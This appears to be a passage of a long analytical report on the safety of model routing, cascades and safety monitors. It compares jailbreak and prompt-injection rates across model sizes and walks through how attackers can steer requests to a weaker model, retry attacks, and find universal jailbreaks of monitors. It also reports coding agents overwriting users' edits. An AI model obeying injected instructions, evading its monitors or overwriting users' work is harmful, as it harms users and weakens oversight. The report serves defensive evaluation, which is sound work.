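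Even a router that works as designed can make a system less safe. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested three routers trained on people's preferences and two commercial ones. One of the five sent every coding and mathematics question, even the easy ones, to the strongest model, but sent jailbreak attempts to weaker models. Jailbreaks often use role-play or storytelling, so a router that has learned to detect hard technical questions may classify them as easy.

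A developer who checks only the quality of answers could miss this, because useful models aren't always secure. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on both usefulness and security. Security included refusing harmful requests and resisting malicious instructions. Foundation-Sec-8B came first for security but ninth for usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B came fourth for usefulness and ninth for security.

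Most existing routers rank models on a single quality score. Zhang and colleagues tested several of these on questions from sources outside the routers' training data, and measured how much of the gap between random and perfect choices each router closed. R2-Router, the best of them on questions from the training sources, closed 32.5% of the gap in usefulness but only 0.3% of the gap in security. Another, NIRT, closed 27% of the usefulness gap and did worse than random on security. A developer who measured only usefulness would have thought both were working. Zhang and colleagues also built a router that predicts usefulness and security separately, and it closed about half of each gap. So at least part of the problem comes from what developers train routers to predict, which they can change.

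Safety can also fall unnoticed when a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and compression level. In nine of them, answer quality held roughly steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the quality score rose by 8 points while refusals fell by 68. Two popular compression methods, AWQ and GPTQ, accounted for seven of the nine. *UniComp* (2026) compared 17 compressed models and found essentially no correlation (−0.04) between how much performance a model kept and how much safety it kept.

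Neither compression study involved a router, and Kadadekar's largest models had only about 7 billion parameters. But a compressed model is an obvious choice for the small model in a routing system, and a developer who approves it on quality alone could unknowingly deploy a much less safe model.

### How an average can hide a weak path

A simple example, with invented numbers, shows why testing the whole system may not reveal the problem. Suppose a router chooses between a large model that complies with 1% of harmful requests and a small one that complies with 10%. The developer tests the system on a set of harmful prompts, and the router sends 90% of them to the large model. The measured rate is

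0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

More than half of the failures come from the tenth of the prompts that went to the small model, even though the overall failure rate looks close to the large model's. An attacker who can reliably get prompts sent to the small model succeeds 10% of the time.

The test also provides little information about the small model. If the developer uses 200 prompts, only about 20 reach the small model, which has a 12% chance of refusing them all. If it does, the system will look about as safe as the large model alone.

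Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) explains. In this example, ten attempts make a large difference.

| Model the attacker reaches | One attempt | Ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
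| The large model every time | 1% | 10% |
| Whichever model the router picks, as in the test | 1.9% | 17% |
| The small model every time | 10% | 65% |

The developer would report a rate of 1.9%, while a persistent attacker who knew how to reach the small model would have a 65% chance of success. This most alarming form of the weakest-path argument assumes that attempts are independent, that the attacker can reach the small model at will, and that a harmful answer does equal damage whichever model writes it.

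Real attempts don't seem to be fully independent. Gray Swan, a security firm, found that a single attempt at a very strong prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the rate would rise to 38% after ten tries and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Opus 5, a newer model, shows a similar shortfall. Its rate rose from 0.2% on one attempt to 2.0% within 15, compared with about 3% if attempts were independent, according to figures quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

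The likely reason is that some requests are much easier to get through than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that repeated attempts at any one prompt can be independent even though the average over many prompts rises more slowly, because easy prompts succeed early while hard ones keep failing. In the extreme case, the small model would always comply with 10% of harmful requests and never with the rest, so ten attempts at each would still succeed on only 10% of them. The large model's rate would likewise stay at 1%. The 65% figure therefore depends on independence, but the small model is far more dangerous than the large one either way. An attacker who learns from each failure might also do better than the formula predicts.

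The attacker's ability to reach the small model matters more. If an attacker can only raise the small model's share of requests from a tenth to a half, the success rate is 5.5% per attempt, not 10%. Wording that fools the router may also make the jailbreak less effective, since both have to work in the same message.

A badly trained router may send harmful prompts to the small model without any effort from the attacker. If it sent 90% of them there, as a router like the one Kassem and colleagues tested might, the success rate would be 9.1% for everybody, but the developer's test would show that. The average is misleading only if the router handles the test prompts well and attackers' prompts badly.

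Cascades differ because every request goes to the small model first. Suppose the deferral rule keeps every harmful answer from the small model but treats every refusal as a weak answer and escalates the request. The large model may then comply with a request the small model refused. If the small model complies with 10% of harmful requests, the large model complies with 1%, and their failures are independent, the cascade's total rate is 10% + 90% × 1% = 10.9%. That is worse than either model alone, but a test of the whole system would again detect it.

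Whether the last assumption, equal harm, holds depends on what the attacker wants. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) argues that a router is a safety policy as well as a way to save money, and that developers should judge it by both the number and the consequences of its errors. If a harmful answer from the small model does only a tenth as much damage as one from the large model, the two paths in the example are equally dangerous.

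According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, that model scores better on alignment (roughly, behaving as its developer intends) than Opus 4.8, which takes over when a classifier flags a request. The combination is therefore slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone, but Anthropic believes it is safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable. That reasoning is persuasive for tasks that need a lot of skill, such as designing a virus, but much less so for prompt injection. If a contract contains a hidden instruction for the office assistant to email a copy to a stranger, a small model can send that email as well as a large one.

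### The case that the choice of models matters more

A third view is that dividing the work changes little in itself, and that developers should pay more attention to which models they use. With lossless speculative decoding, for example, the small model's drafts change the speed of the output but not its distribution. Routing for safety may not add much either. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) found in *False Floors* that a single well-chosen model can do about as well as a safety router on unfamiliar kinds of request.

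Wang and Mannby's experiments also support this view, despite their paper's title. They repeated the archivist test with the strong model delegating to another copy of itself. The system got 0 of 180 facts wrong in Claude Code and 1 of 180 in Codex, about the same as with no delegation. Delegation caused errors when a weak model did the reading. A developer who used Haiku for the whole job would have got 22 facts wrong, slightly more than the divided system's 20.

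The biggest model isn't always the best choice. In one prompt-injection test in the Opus 5 system card, with Anthropic's extra safeguards off and extended thinking on, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, 3.7% against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5. On the benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes, however, Sonnet 5 did worst. Attackers got through within 15 attempts 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.6% for Mythos 5. A developer would have to test for the attacks a product is likely to face.

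This view is convincing about how to interpret experiments, but it is less useful to a developer who has already decided to save money. The best single model may be too expensive to use for everything, and dividing the work is often the reason a product includes a weaker model. The view also fits poorly with Anthropic's use of fallback for Fable 5, where the alternative was to delay the release. And a well-chosen set of models won't protect users if the router breaks and sends their requests to the wrong one.

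### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement is about facts, and the answers may differ between systems. It comes down to five questions.

1. How safe are small models? The weakest-path argument depends on the small model being clearly less safe than the large one. Small models also work as safety classifiers, so the case for control points depends on their being good at spotting harmful requests, even if they are bad at answering them.

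2. How good is the choice of model, and can an attacker steer it? If routers reliably send dangerous requests to the model that handles them best, dividing the work makes a system safer. If attackers can pick the model themselves, the weakest model's failure rate is the one that matters.

3. What does checking by a larger model achieve? Lossless checking removes the small model's influence on the output. Looser checks may let some of its mistakes through, and a large model that reads only a small model's report may have no way to tell that something is missing.

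4. What does separating planning from execution achieve? A planner that never reads the contract can't be misled by instructions hidden in it, but the executor still can.

5. Do tests cover every path? An average of 1.9% is reassuring only if the developer also knows the rate for each model, how often real requests reach it, and whether either has changed since the test.

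## How safe small models are when they answer and when they stand guard

People who call a small model the weak point of a system can mean two different things. The model may be easier to talk into a harmful answer, or it may be less able to give a useful one. Being easy to persuade makes a model more dangerous, while being bad at the task makes it less so. A rough measure of the risk from each harmful request multiplies the two:

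risk = chance that the model complies × chance that its answer is useful

As a made-up example, suppose a large model complies with 1% of harmful requests and 80% of those answers would help the person asking. It then gives useful help on 0.8% of harmful requests. If a small model complies with 10% but only 5% of its answers would help, it gives useful help on 0.5%. The small model is slightly safer here even though it complies ten times as often, but modest changes to either rate can reverse the ranking.

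| What changes | Large model | Small model | Riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% × 80% = 0.8% | 10% × 5% = 0.5% | Large |
| The small model gets better at the task | 1% × 80% = 0.8% | 10% × 10% = 1% | Small |
| The small model gets easier to persuade | 1% × 80% = 0.8% | 20% × 5% = 1% | Small |
| The large model gets harder to persuade | 0.5% × 80% = 0.4% | 10% × 5% = 0.5% | Small |
| The harm takes no skill | 1% × 100% = 1% | 10% × 100% = 10% | Small |

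In the top row, the small model complies 10 times as often, but its answers are 16 times less likely to help, so it is the safer model. It becomes the riskier one when the factor for compliance is larger than the factor for usefulness.

Biological weapons and self-harm are at opposite ends of the table. Making a weapon takes many steps, so a model that is somewhat worse at each step is far worse at the whole project. If a large model gets each step right 95% of the time and a small one 80%, and nobody corrects their mistakes, the large model completes 20 steps 36% of the time and the small one 1%. Encouraging a suicidal person to harm themselves takes no skill. A small model's answer can do as much damage as a large one's, so their relative risk depends only on how often each model complies.

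### How useful a small model's harmful answers are

A jailbreak often makes a model's answers worse, because the model has to process the text the attacker uses to disguise the question as well as the question itself. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on five sets of multiple-choice biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while the much larger Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. Scores fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on those that needed recall.

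Jailbreaking therefore widens the gap in usefulness. If the same losses applied to the invented example, the large model's risk would fall from 0.8% to 0.74% and the small model's from 0.5% to 0.33%. Exam scores are only a loose guide to whether an answer would help a criminal, but the direction of the effect favours sending dangerous requests to small models. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to spoil a large model's answers.

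Small models have improved a great deal, however, and 5% may be far too low for some kinds of harm. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, its newest small model, in October 2026. In a summary on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) treats Haiku 5.5 as able to give significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. On four automated tests of that ability, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, a larger and older model. Anthropic gave it the same protections against biological and chemical misuse as Opus 5.

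Developing new weapons, by contrast, takes rare expertise and long, open-ended research. Haiku 5.5 struggled with research tasks of that kind, and Anthropic rates it well below Opus 5.5. In one part of one test, it beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, but it could make little use of its predictions when designing new sequences.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper one; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly treats all three as High risk in both biology and cybersecurity. A developer who sends dangerous requests to a small model can still expect it to give less capable help with the hardest projects, but can no longer assume it is harmless.

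### Small and large Claude models on the same tests

Anthropic runs the same tests on models of every size, mostly without the extra safeguards in its products, so its published results allow an unusually direct comparison between small and large models. Haiku is the smallest line, Sonnet is in the middle, and Opus and Mythos are the most capable.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.1 |
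|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful coding requests | 66.6% | 84.3% | 85.2% | 81.0% | 88.5% |
| Refused harmful tasks on a computer | 58.9% | 82.6% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more than Opus 5.5 on both tests. The coding test has only 61 harmful requests, each run ten times, so the gap of 3.3 points amounts to about two requests, and it would be fairer to call the two models equal. The two Haikus, which Anthropic released a year apart, differ much more, by 18 points on coding and 24 on computer tasks. The year between releases made far more difference to the refusal rate than the difference in size between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

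A model can score well on such tests by refusing everything, but Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of security requests that Anthropic permits, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. In another test, an AI model played a user and tried over long conversations to get Haiku 5.5 to break Anthropic's rules on elections. When tested through the API, Haiku 5.5 behaved properly throughout 99% of these conversations, the best result of any recent Claude model.

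Refusing too much does seem to explain part of an earlier result. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the harmful coding requests and Opus 5 refused 89.0%. But Sonnet 5 helped with only 91.6% of the permitted ones, compared with 99.8% for Opus 5. A developer who compared only how often they refused harmful requests would choose Sonnet 5, which is slightly safer but turns away many more security professionals.

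Model size still makes a clear difference in resisting prompt injection. On a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government testing institutes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5, 1.0% against Opus 5.5, and 83.2% against Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5's rate varied widely by task. It was 0.2% for coding, 4.0% for using tools, and 24.4% for operating a computer through the screen by clicking and typing. The office assistant that opens a contract and calls an email tool would be closer to the tool-use case than to the screen-based one.

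Anthropic also used an automated attacker trained against earlier Claude models. On coding tasks, it succeeded in 58% of attempts against Haiku 4.5 and less than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5, which puts Haiku 5.5 level with the largest models. This is good evidence that old attacks no longer work on Haiku 5.5, but an attacker trained against Haiku 5.5 itself might do much better.

When Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* described it as comparing favourably on many alignment measures with the larger Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. It still obeyed instructions hidden in an email, so good behaviour towards an honest user is not reliable evidence that a model will resist such attacks. Haiku 4.5 was also the weak reader in Claude Code that Wang and Mannby found could be misled by forged records, so a developer using its successor might see fewer errors than they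 did.

Among the larger models, which one resists attacks best depends on the task. With extended thinking on, Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 0.31% of attempts in a coding environment and against Opus 5 in 0.56%. When the models worked through a computer screen, it succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 2.25% of attempts and against Opus 5 in 0.54%.

### Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 look different from Anthropic's, mainly because the scores for each model size are so close together. The table gives the share of test cases in which each model responded safely, without the classifiers OpenAI adds in its products.

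| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with violent crime | 93.4% | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| The most dangerous biology requests | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Long simulated conversations about self-harm | 85.6% | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| Injections through search and tool calls | 91.0% | 94.6% | 89.7% |
| Not overwriting a user's own changes to files | 83% | 81% | 73% |

OpenAI built most of these tests from cases that its earlier models handled badly, so the failure rates are far above those in ordinary use. Luna scored higher than Sol in six of eight categories of forbidden content, usually by a point or less. The clear exception was gore, where Luna scored 58.5% to Sol's 70.8%.

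The self-harm result is more surprising, since the flagship did worst in the kind of conversation where skill matters least. A month later OpenAI updated Sol and Luna for ChatGPT and tested them at their lowest reasoning settings, which is how most people use them. OpenAI's report on the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives 90.1% for Sol and 91.1% for Luna on the same kind of conversation. Sol did clearly better on a benchmark of health questions that clinicians might ask, scoring 54.0 to Luna's 44.1. On these figures, Sol is no less likely than Luna to give a dangerous reply, so the best reason to send a distressed user to Sol, the larger model, is that it may give better help.

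A coding agent can overwrite a user's work even when there is no attacker. OpenAI tested for this by planting a user's edits in the files that an agent was working on and checking whether the agent preserved them. Luna failed in 27% of cases and Sol in 17%. A developer who looks only at refusals and jailbreaks would miss this weakness, which matters most for a small model with permission to change things.

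OpenAI's test and Gray Swan's benchmark gave different results on prompt injection. OpenAI found Sol and Luna about equally resistant. When Anthropic ran Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. The choice of attacks probably accounts for much of the difference. OpenAI used attacks it already knew, while Gray Swan collected attacks from people competing to find them and kept 1,130 that worked on many models. Anthropic was testing a competitor's products, though it did not create the benchmark alone. The Gray Swan result is more worrying for a developer who plans to let Luna read strangers' documents.

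These figures are already becoming outdated. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added more injection results to the GPT-5.6 card in August, with low failure rates against attacks typed directly into the chat and higher rates against attacks that came through tools. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, is significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol.

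### Why size is a poor guide

Researchers can test open-weight models in more sizes and from more makers, and here too the smallest isn't reliably the easiest to jailbreak. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models and found that attacks tended to succeed less often on larger ones, but with so few models the correlation (−0.64) could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Among three of the models, attack success differed more by maker than by size. Attacks worked 30.8% of the time on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 18.4% on one with 8 billion, but 62.0% on Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model.

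In *JailBound* (2026), the mid-sized Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma models, with 14, 9 and 12 billion parameters respectively, were easier to jailbreak than the smaller and larger models tested from the same families. *JailBound* also measured how many kinds of harmful request each model could be led to answer. Gemma's 1-billion-parameter model did much worse on this measure than OpenChat-3.5-7B, although OpenChat had the highest average attack success of all the models tested.

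Small models may resist some attacks because they don't understand them. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) tested many models with harmful requests written as verse. GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused more consistently than larger models in the same families. The paper offers two hypotheses that need more testing, which are that the small models couldn't work out the request in the poem or that they refuse when an input looks strange. If they refused because they didn't understand, the protection will fade as small models improve, and it may already be weaker in Haiku 5.5.

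Changing the prompt can repair some of the weakness. In *Systematic Evaluation*, adding a reminder about responsible behaviour cut successful jailbreaks from 50% to 10% on the Mistral model and from 45% to 5% on the larger Llama. Those results come from 20 prompts per model and a scoring program with known faults, and nobody measured how many harmless requests the reminder made the models refuse. But the reminder takes so little work to add that a developer can reasonably try it.

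### Whether reasoning models follow safety rules more consistently

In 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route conversations involving distress to reasoning models, saying that these models follow safety rules more consistently and are harder to manipulate. If this is true in general, a developer can make a system safer by sending sensitive requests to whichever model reasons longest.

Some of OpenAI's later results support the statement, but others undercut it. In the July 2026 system card, the reasoning version of GPT-5.5 scored 91.7% on requests about self-harm. In the August report, the original GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast version, scored 84.4%. Instant was worse than the reasoning version in six of the eight categories of forbidden content and level in the other two, which broadly fits OpenAI's statement. OpenAI then updated Instant twice. By June it scored 93.7% on self-harm and matched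 or beat the reasoning version in seven of the eight categories.

In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the June version of Instant scored 96.7%, against 86.8% for GPT-5.5 in the July card. OpenAI warns against close comparisons between system cards because it keeps changing the tests and the models, so small differences mean little. But a shift this broad suggests that a few months of safety training can make a fast model safer by as much as reasoning does.

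Anthropic's tests come closer to isolating the effect, since they compare one model with its extended thinking switched on and off. The attacks are prompt injections, whereas OpenAI was talking mainly about users' own prompts. Over three models and three settings, thinking lowered the attack success rate in four comparisons and raised it in five. Six of the nine differences were under one percentage point. The other three were large and pointed in different directions:

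| Model and setting | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.0% | 17.4% |
| Opus 4.8, web browsing | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 5, using a computer screen | 2.3% | 6.0% |

With thinking, the same model became much safer in one job and much less safe in another. OpenAI's statement may well have been true of its own models in 2025, but a developer can't rely on it to build a router without comparing the current versions of both models on the requests in question.

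### What a small model has to do as a guard

A safety classifier has an easier task than a model that answers, since it only has to recognise a dangerous request and needs little information about how to carry one out. But the poetry result suggests that a small model that can't decipher a disguised request, though fairly safe when answering it, may be a poor guard because it may pass the request to a large model that can decipher it.

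Two numbers describe a guard's performance: recall, the share of harmful requests it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags. As with detecting distressed users, even a guard that does well on both will raise mostly false alarms, because harmful requests are rare.

Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A fast classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 95 of the harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. If the developer blocked every flagged request, they would block about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one.

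So the developer adds a slower, more careful monitor that reads only the flagged requests. It catches 90% of the harmful requests that reach it and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the fast classifier | 95 | 9,999 |
| Flagged by the slower monitor too | about 86 | about 500 |

About one flag in seven is now right, up from fewer than one in a hundred. The arrangement is also cheap because, as in a cascade, the more expensive model runs on only a small share of requests. If the classifier costs 1 unit per request and the monitor costs 100, the average cost is 1 + 0.0101 × 100, or about 2 units, compared with 100 for running the monitor on everything.

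The drawback is that about 14 of every 100 harmful requests get through. Five of them never reach the monitor because the fast classifier misses them. The combined recall is 95% × 90% = 85.5%, lower than that of either part. Developers therefore tend to set the classifier to flag too much and rely on the monitor to clear the false alarms. They could also send the monitor some borderline requests that the classifier didn't flag, which would give it a chance to catch some of those five.

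Another option is to run both on every request and block whatever either one flags. If they make their mistakes independently, that raises recall to 99.5%, but it also blocks about 59,500 harmless requests instead of 500.

Real guards are likely to perform worse than calculated here. Harmless requests reach the monitor only if they already looked suspicious, so it may wrongly flag many more than 5% of them. A competent attacker also makes harmful requests look harmless, so both parts of the guard can miss the same request.

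### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's guards perform

OpenAI monitored GPT-5.3-Codex in two stages. It set the fast classifier to catch at least 90% of everything related to cybersecurity, harmful or not. It then tested the slower monitor on deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. The slower monitor caught 77.8% of the users' prompts and 88.8% of the model's responses that it should have caught.

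For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the recall of the whole chain. It was 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity, again on hard cases. Cybersecurity may be harder because attackers and defenders do so much of the same work. The separate figures for prompts and responses also suggest how much the second look adds:

| | Prompt alone | Response alone | Overall | If the misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
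| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

The last column shows what the overall figure would be if the check on the prompt and the check on the response missed harmful exchanges independently. In cybersecurity, checking both catches barely more than checking the response alone. The monitor apparently misses the same conversations on both checks, so a developer can't reliably estimate the combined miss rate of two similar guards by multiplying their individual rates.

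Recall on a fixed set of examples is also a poor measure of how well a monitor withstands attackers who keep trying. OpenAI paid people to look for universal jailbreaks of the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor, meaning ones that work on many different requests, and they found six in 1,375 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, developed one in about ten hours. It found more in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours, although OpenAI had let it read the monitor's reasoning, which a real attacker couldn't do. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it was told about, and the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

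With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI's repairs. The jailbreak barely reduced Sol's ability, so the safeguards accounted for nearly all the protection.

One of Anthropic's guards against prompt injection is a set of probes that inspect whatever a tool returns, such as a web page or an email, before the model acts on it. Anthropic's published figures show that in coding, the probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 with thinking off from 17.4% to 4.1%. They helped less when the model operated a computer through its screen, where the rate with thinking on fell from 7.1% to 5.1%.

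Anthropic's strongest setting, called auto mode, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before the model takes them, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier. In the browser test, where Mythos 5 was about 30 times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5, auto mode reduced both to zero successes in 1,290 attempts. The true rate could still be around 0.2%, or higher because the attempts shared 129 scenarios. The probes and the classifier do different jobs, which may be why they combine better than OpenAI's checks on the prompt and the response. Researchers in AI control study a harder version of the task, in which a weaker but trusted model has to catch deliberate misbehaviour by a stronger one.

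Models in the same family don't always have the same guards. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI introduced activation classifiers on Sol and Terra. These resemble the probe on Opus 5 and can pause an answer while another check runs. Because such a detector works from the large model's own processing, it may need less capability of its own than a classifier that reads only text. Luna has the two-stage monitor but no activation classifiers. It is also the model on which users may retry a request that OpenAI is holding for an extra check.

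In the example at the start of this section, a guard that misses 14.5% of harmful requests would cut the large model's risk from 0.8% to about 0.12%. A small model with no guard would stay at 0.5% and become the more dangerous of the two. Luna is in a better position because it has most of the same protection and refuses about as often as Sol. But OpenAI rates it High risk in the same two subjects, so its lighter guard is safe only to the extent that its answers are less useful to an attacker than Sol's.

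## Whether a safety router does better than one well-chosen model

A safety router sends each request to the model that seems likely to handle it most safely. If the models have different weaknesses, a good router can be safer than any of them alone. But a developer could instead test the models and use the safest one they can afford for everything. The router is worth the extra complexity only if it does better than that one model.

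Researchers have compared routers and cascades with single models much more often on accuracy than on harm. The accuracy results show how these systems work and how much they improve on single models.

### Setting a deferral threshold

A cascade keeps the small model's answer if its confidence score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, a developer runs both models on calibration data (questions with known answers). For example, the developer might group 100 questions by how confident the small model was.

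| Small model's confidence | Questions | Small model right | Large model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 38 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Below 0.7 | 30 | 12 | 21 |

The small model alone gets 74 right. A threshold of 0.7 escalates the bottom 30 questions and raises the total to 83. A threshold of 0.9 escalates 60 questions and raises the total to 86, the same as the large model alone. The first 30 escalations add nine correct answers and the next 30 add only three, so a developer on a tight budget would choose 0.7. They would then check the choice on fresh questions, because a threshold can work well on the calibration data by luck.

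The usual measure of a confidence score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. If three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Because AUROC depends only on how the score ranks answers, it doesn't change with the developer's choice of threshold.

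A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a good cascade. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for the accuracy a two-model cascade gains over escalating the same number of questions at random, averaged over all escalation rates:

gain = a(1 − a)(A − ½) − b(1 − b)(B − ½)

Here a and b are the shares of questions that the small and large models get right, and A and B are the score's AUROCs for predicting whether the small and large models, respectively, would be right. If a = 0.6, b = 0.8, A = 0.8 and B = 0.6, the gain is 5.6 percentage points. If B is also 0.8, the gain falls to 2.4 points, although the score predicts the small model's mistakes just as well. A high B means that the score mostly reflects how hard the question is, so the cascade passes on many questions that the large model also gets wrong.

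### What cascades and routers gain in accuracy

Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models, including Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o, on five sets of questions with nine confidence scores. The seven scores that estimate confidence had AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.80 in the two-model cascades. Those cascades beat the best single model available for the same money by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points, averaged over a range of budgets. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. Two models are therefore usually enough, and using only two also leaves a developer fewer paths to test for safety.

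The comparison was fair because Bouchard chose both the cascade and the single model using one half of the questions and tested them on the other half. But Bouchard split the questions at random, so both halves contained the same kinds of questions.

Routers seem to gain less, probably because they have to choose a model before seeing an answer. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, tested routers over eight small open-weight models on four sets of questions. A perfect router, which always picked a model with the right answer if there was one, would have beaten the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points. The best real router beat it by 1.4 to 2.6 points. When Shihab and colleagues allowed for having tried several routing policies, the results on all four sets were compatible with no gain.

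### When one large model costs less overall

Bouchard's comparison holds the budget fixed. A developer who can afford the large model for everything should also consider what mistakes cost. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put everything into dollars:

total cost per question = cost of running the models + cost of waiting + (chance of an error × cost of an error)

Suppose a cascade saves 1 cent per question compared with using the large model for everything, but gets ten more questions wrong in every hundred. It breaks even if an error costs 10 cents, because the ten extra errors then cost $1, the same amount the cascade saves on a hundred questions. If errors cost more, the large model alone is cheaper.

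The measured figure was about the same in the experiment, on some of the hardest questions in a well-known mathematics benchmark. When waiting time was free, the large model alone generally beat a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. A cascade is also faster when the small model's answer is good enough, so the break-even cost of an error rises with the cost of waiting. It was $10 when waiting cost 50 cents a minute and $1,000 when waiting cost $10 a minute.

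For comparison, Zellinger and Thomson estimate from American malpractice data that a diagnostic error costs about $333, assuming an average payout of $500,000 and one lawsuit per 1,500 errors. The estimate counts only the cost to the doctor or insurer, so the cost to patients could be much higher.

A cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as its first model was an exception, beating the large model even when an error cost $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but much better at detecting its own mistakes. It also graded all the answers in the experiment, which may have biased the results slightly in its favour. A developer building a cascade should therefore test the small model's ability to detect its own mistakes as well as its accuracy.

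### Why a threshold tuned for accuracy is not tuned for harm

A confidence score estimates whether an answer is correct, and a harmful answer can be correct. If a small model gives accurate instructions for making a poison, its confidence score may well be high, in which case the cascade will keep the answer.

Harmful requests are also too rare to affect the tuning. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, handling all of them badly changes the overall success rate by 0.01 percentage points, so a developer who picks the threshold with the highest overall success rate won't notice these failures.

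Mistakes also differ in how much damage they do. Suppose the office assistant handles 10,000 requests and the developer can afford to escalate 1,000 of them. One rule escalates the answers with the lowest confidence. The other escalates every request to send a confidential document, however confident the small model is, and uses the rest of the budget on low-confidence answers. Suppose also that a minor error costs $1 and sending a confidential document to the wrong person costs $5,000.

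| Rule | Minor errors | Documents sent to the wrong person | Requests handled correctly | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate by confidence | 200 | 4 | 97.96% | $20,200 |
| Escalate by consequence first | 300 | 1 | 96.99% | $5,300 |

Tuning for accuracy would select the rule that costs almost four times as much.

Abbas and colleagues propose a general method to account for severity. The developer sets a price for each kind of error, multiplies that price by the error's probability, and adds the results to the costs of running the models, retrying and human review. For harms that have no sensible price, such as a severe clinical error, the developer sets a maximum probability that the system may not exceed, however much money a riskier version would save. These limits must apply to low-value requests as well as high-value ones, since a router that maximises profit would otherwise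 spend less on protecting customers who pay less.

No experiments have tested the method. Someone still has to choose the prices and limits, and Abbas and colleagues point out that the company running the system has an interest in setting them loosely. But the central recommendation is sound and fairly easy to follow, because a developer can often tell from the tools involved that a request could do serious damage, even when it is hard to tell whether the answer will be right.

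### Choosing the comparison model fairly
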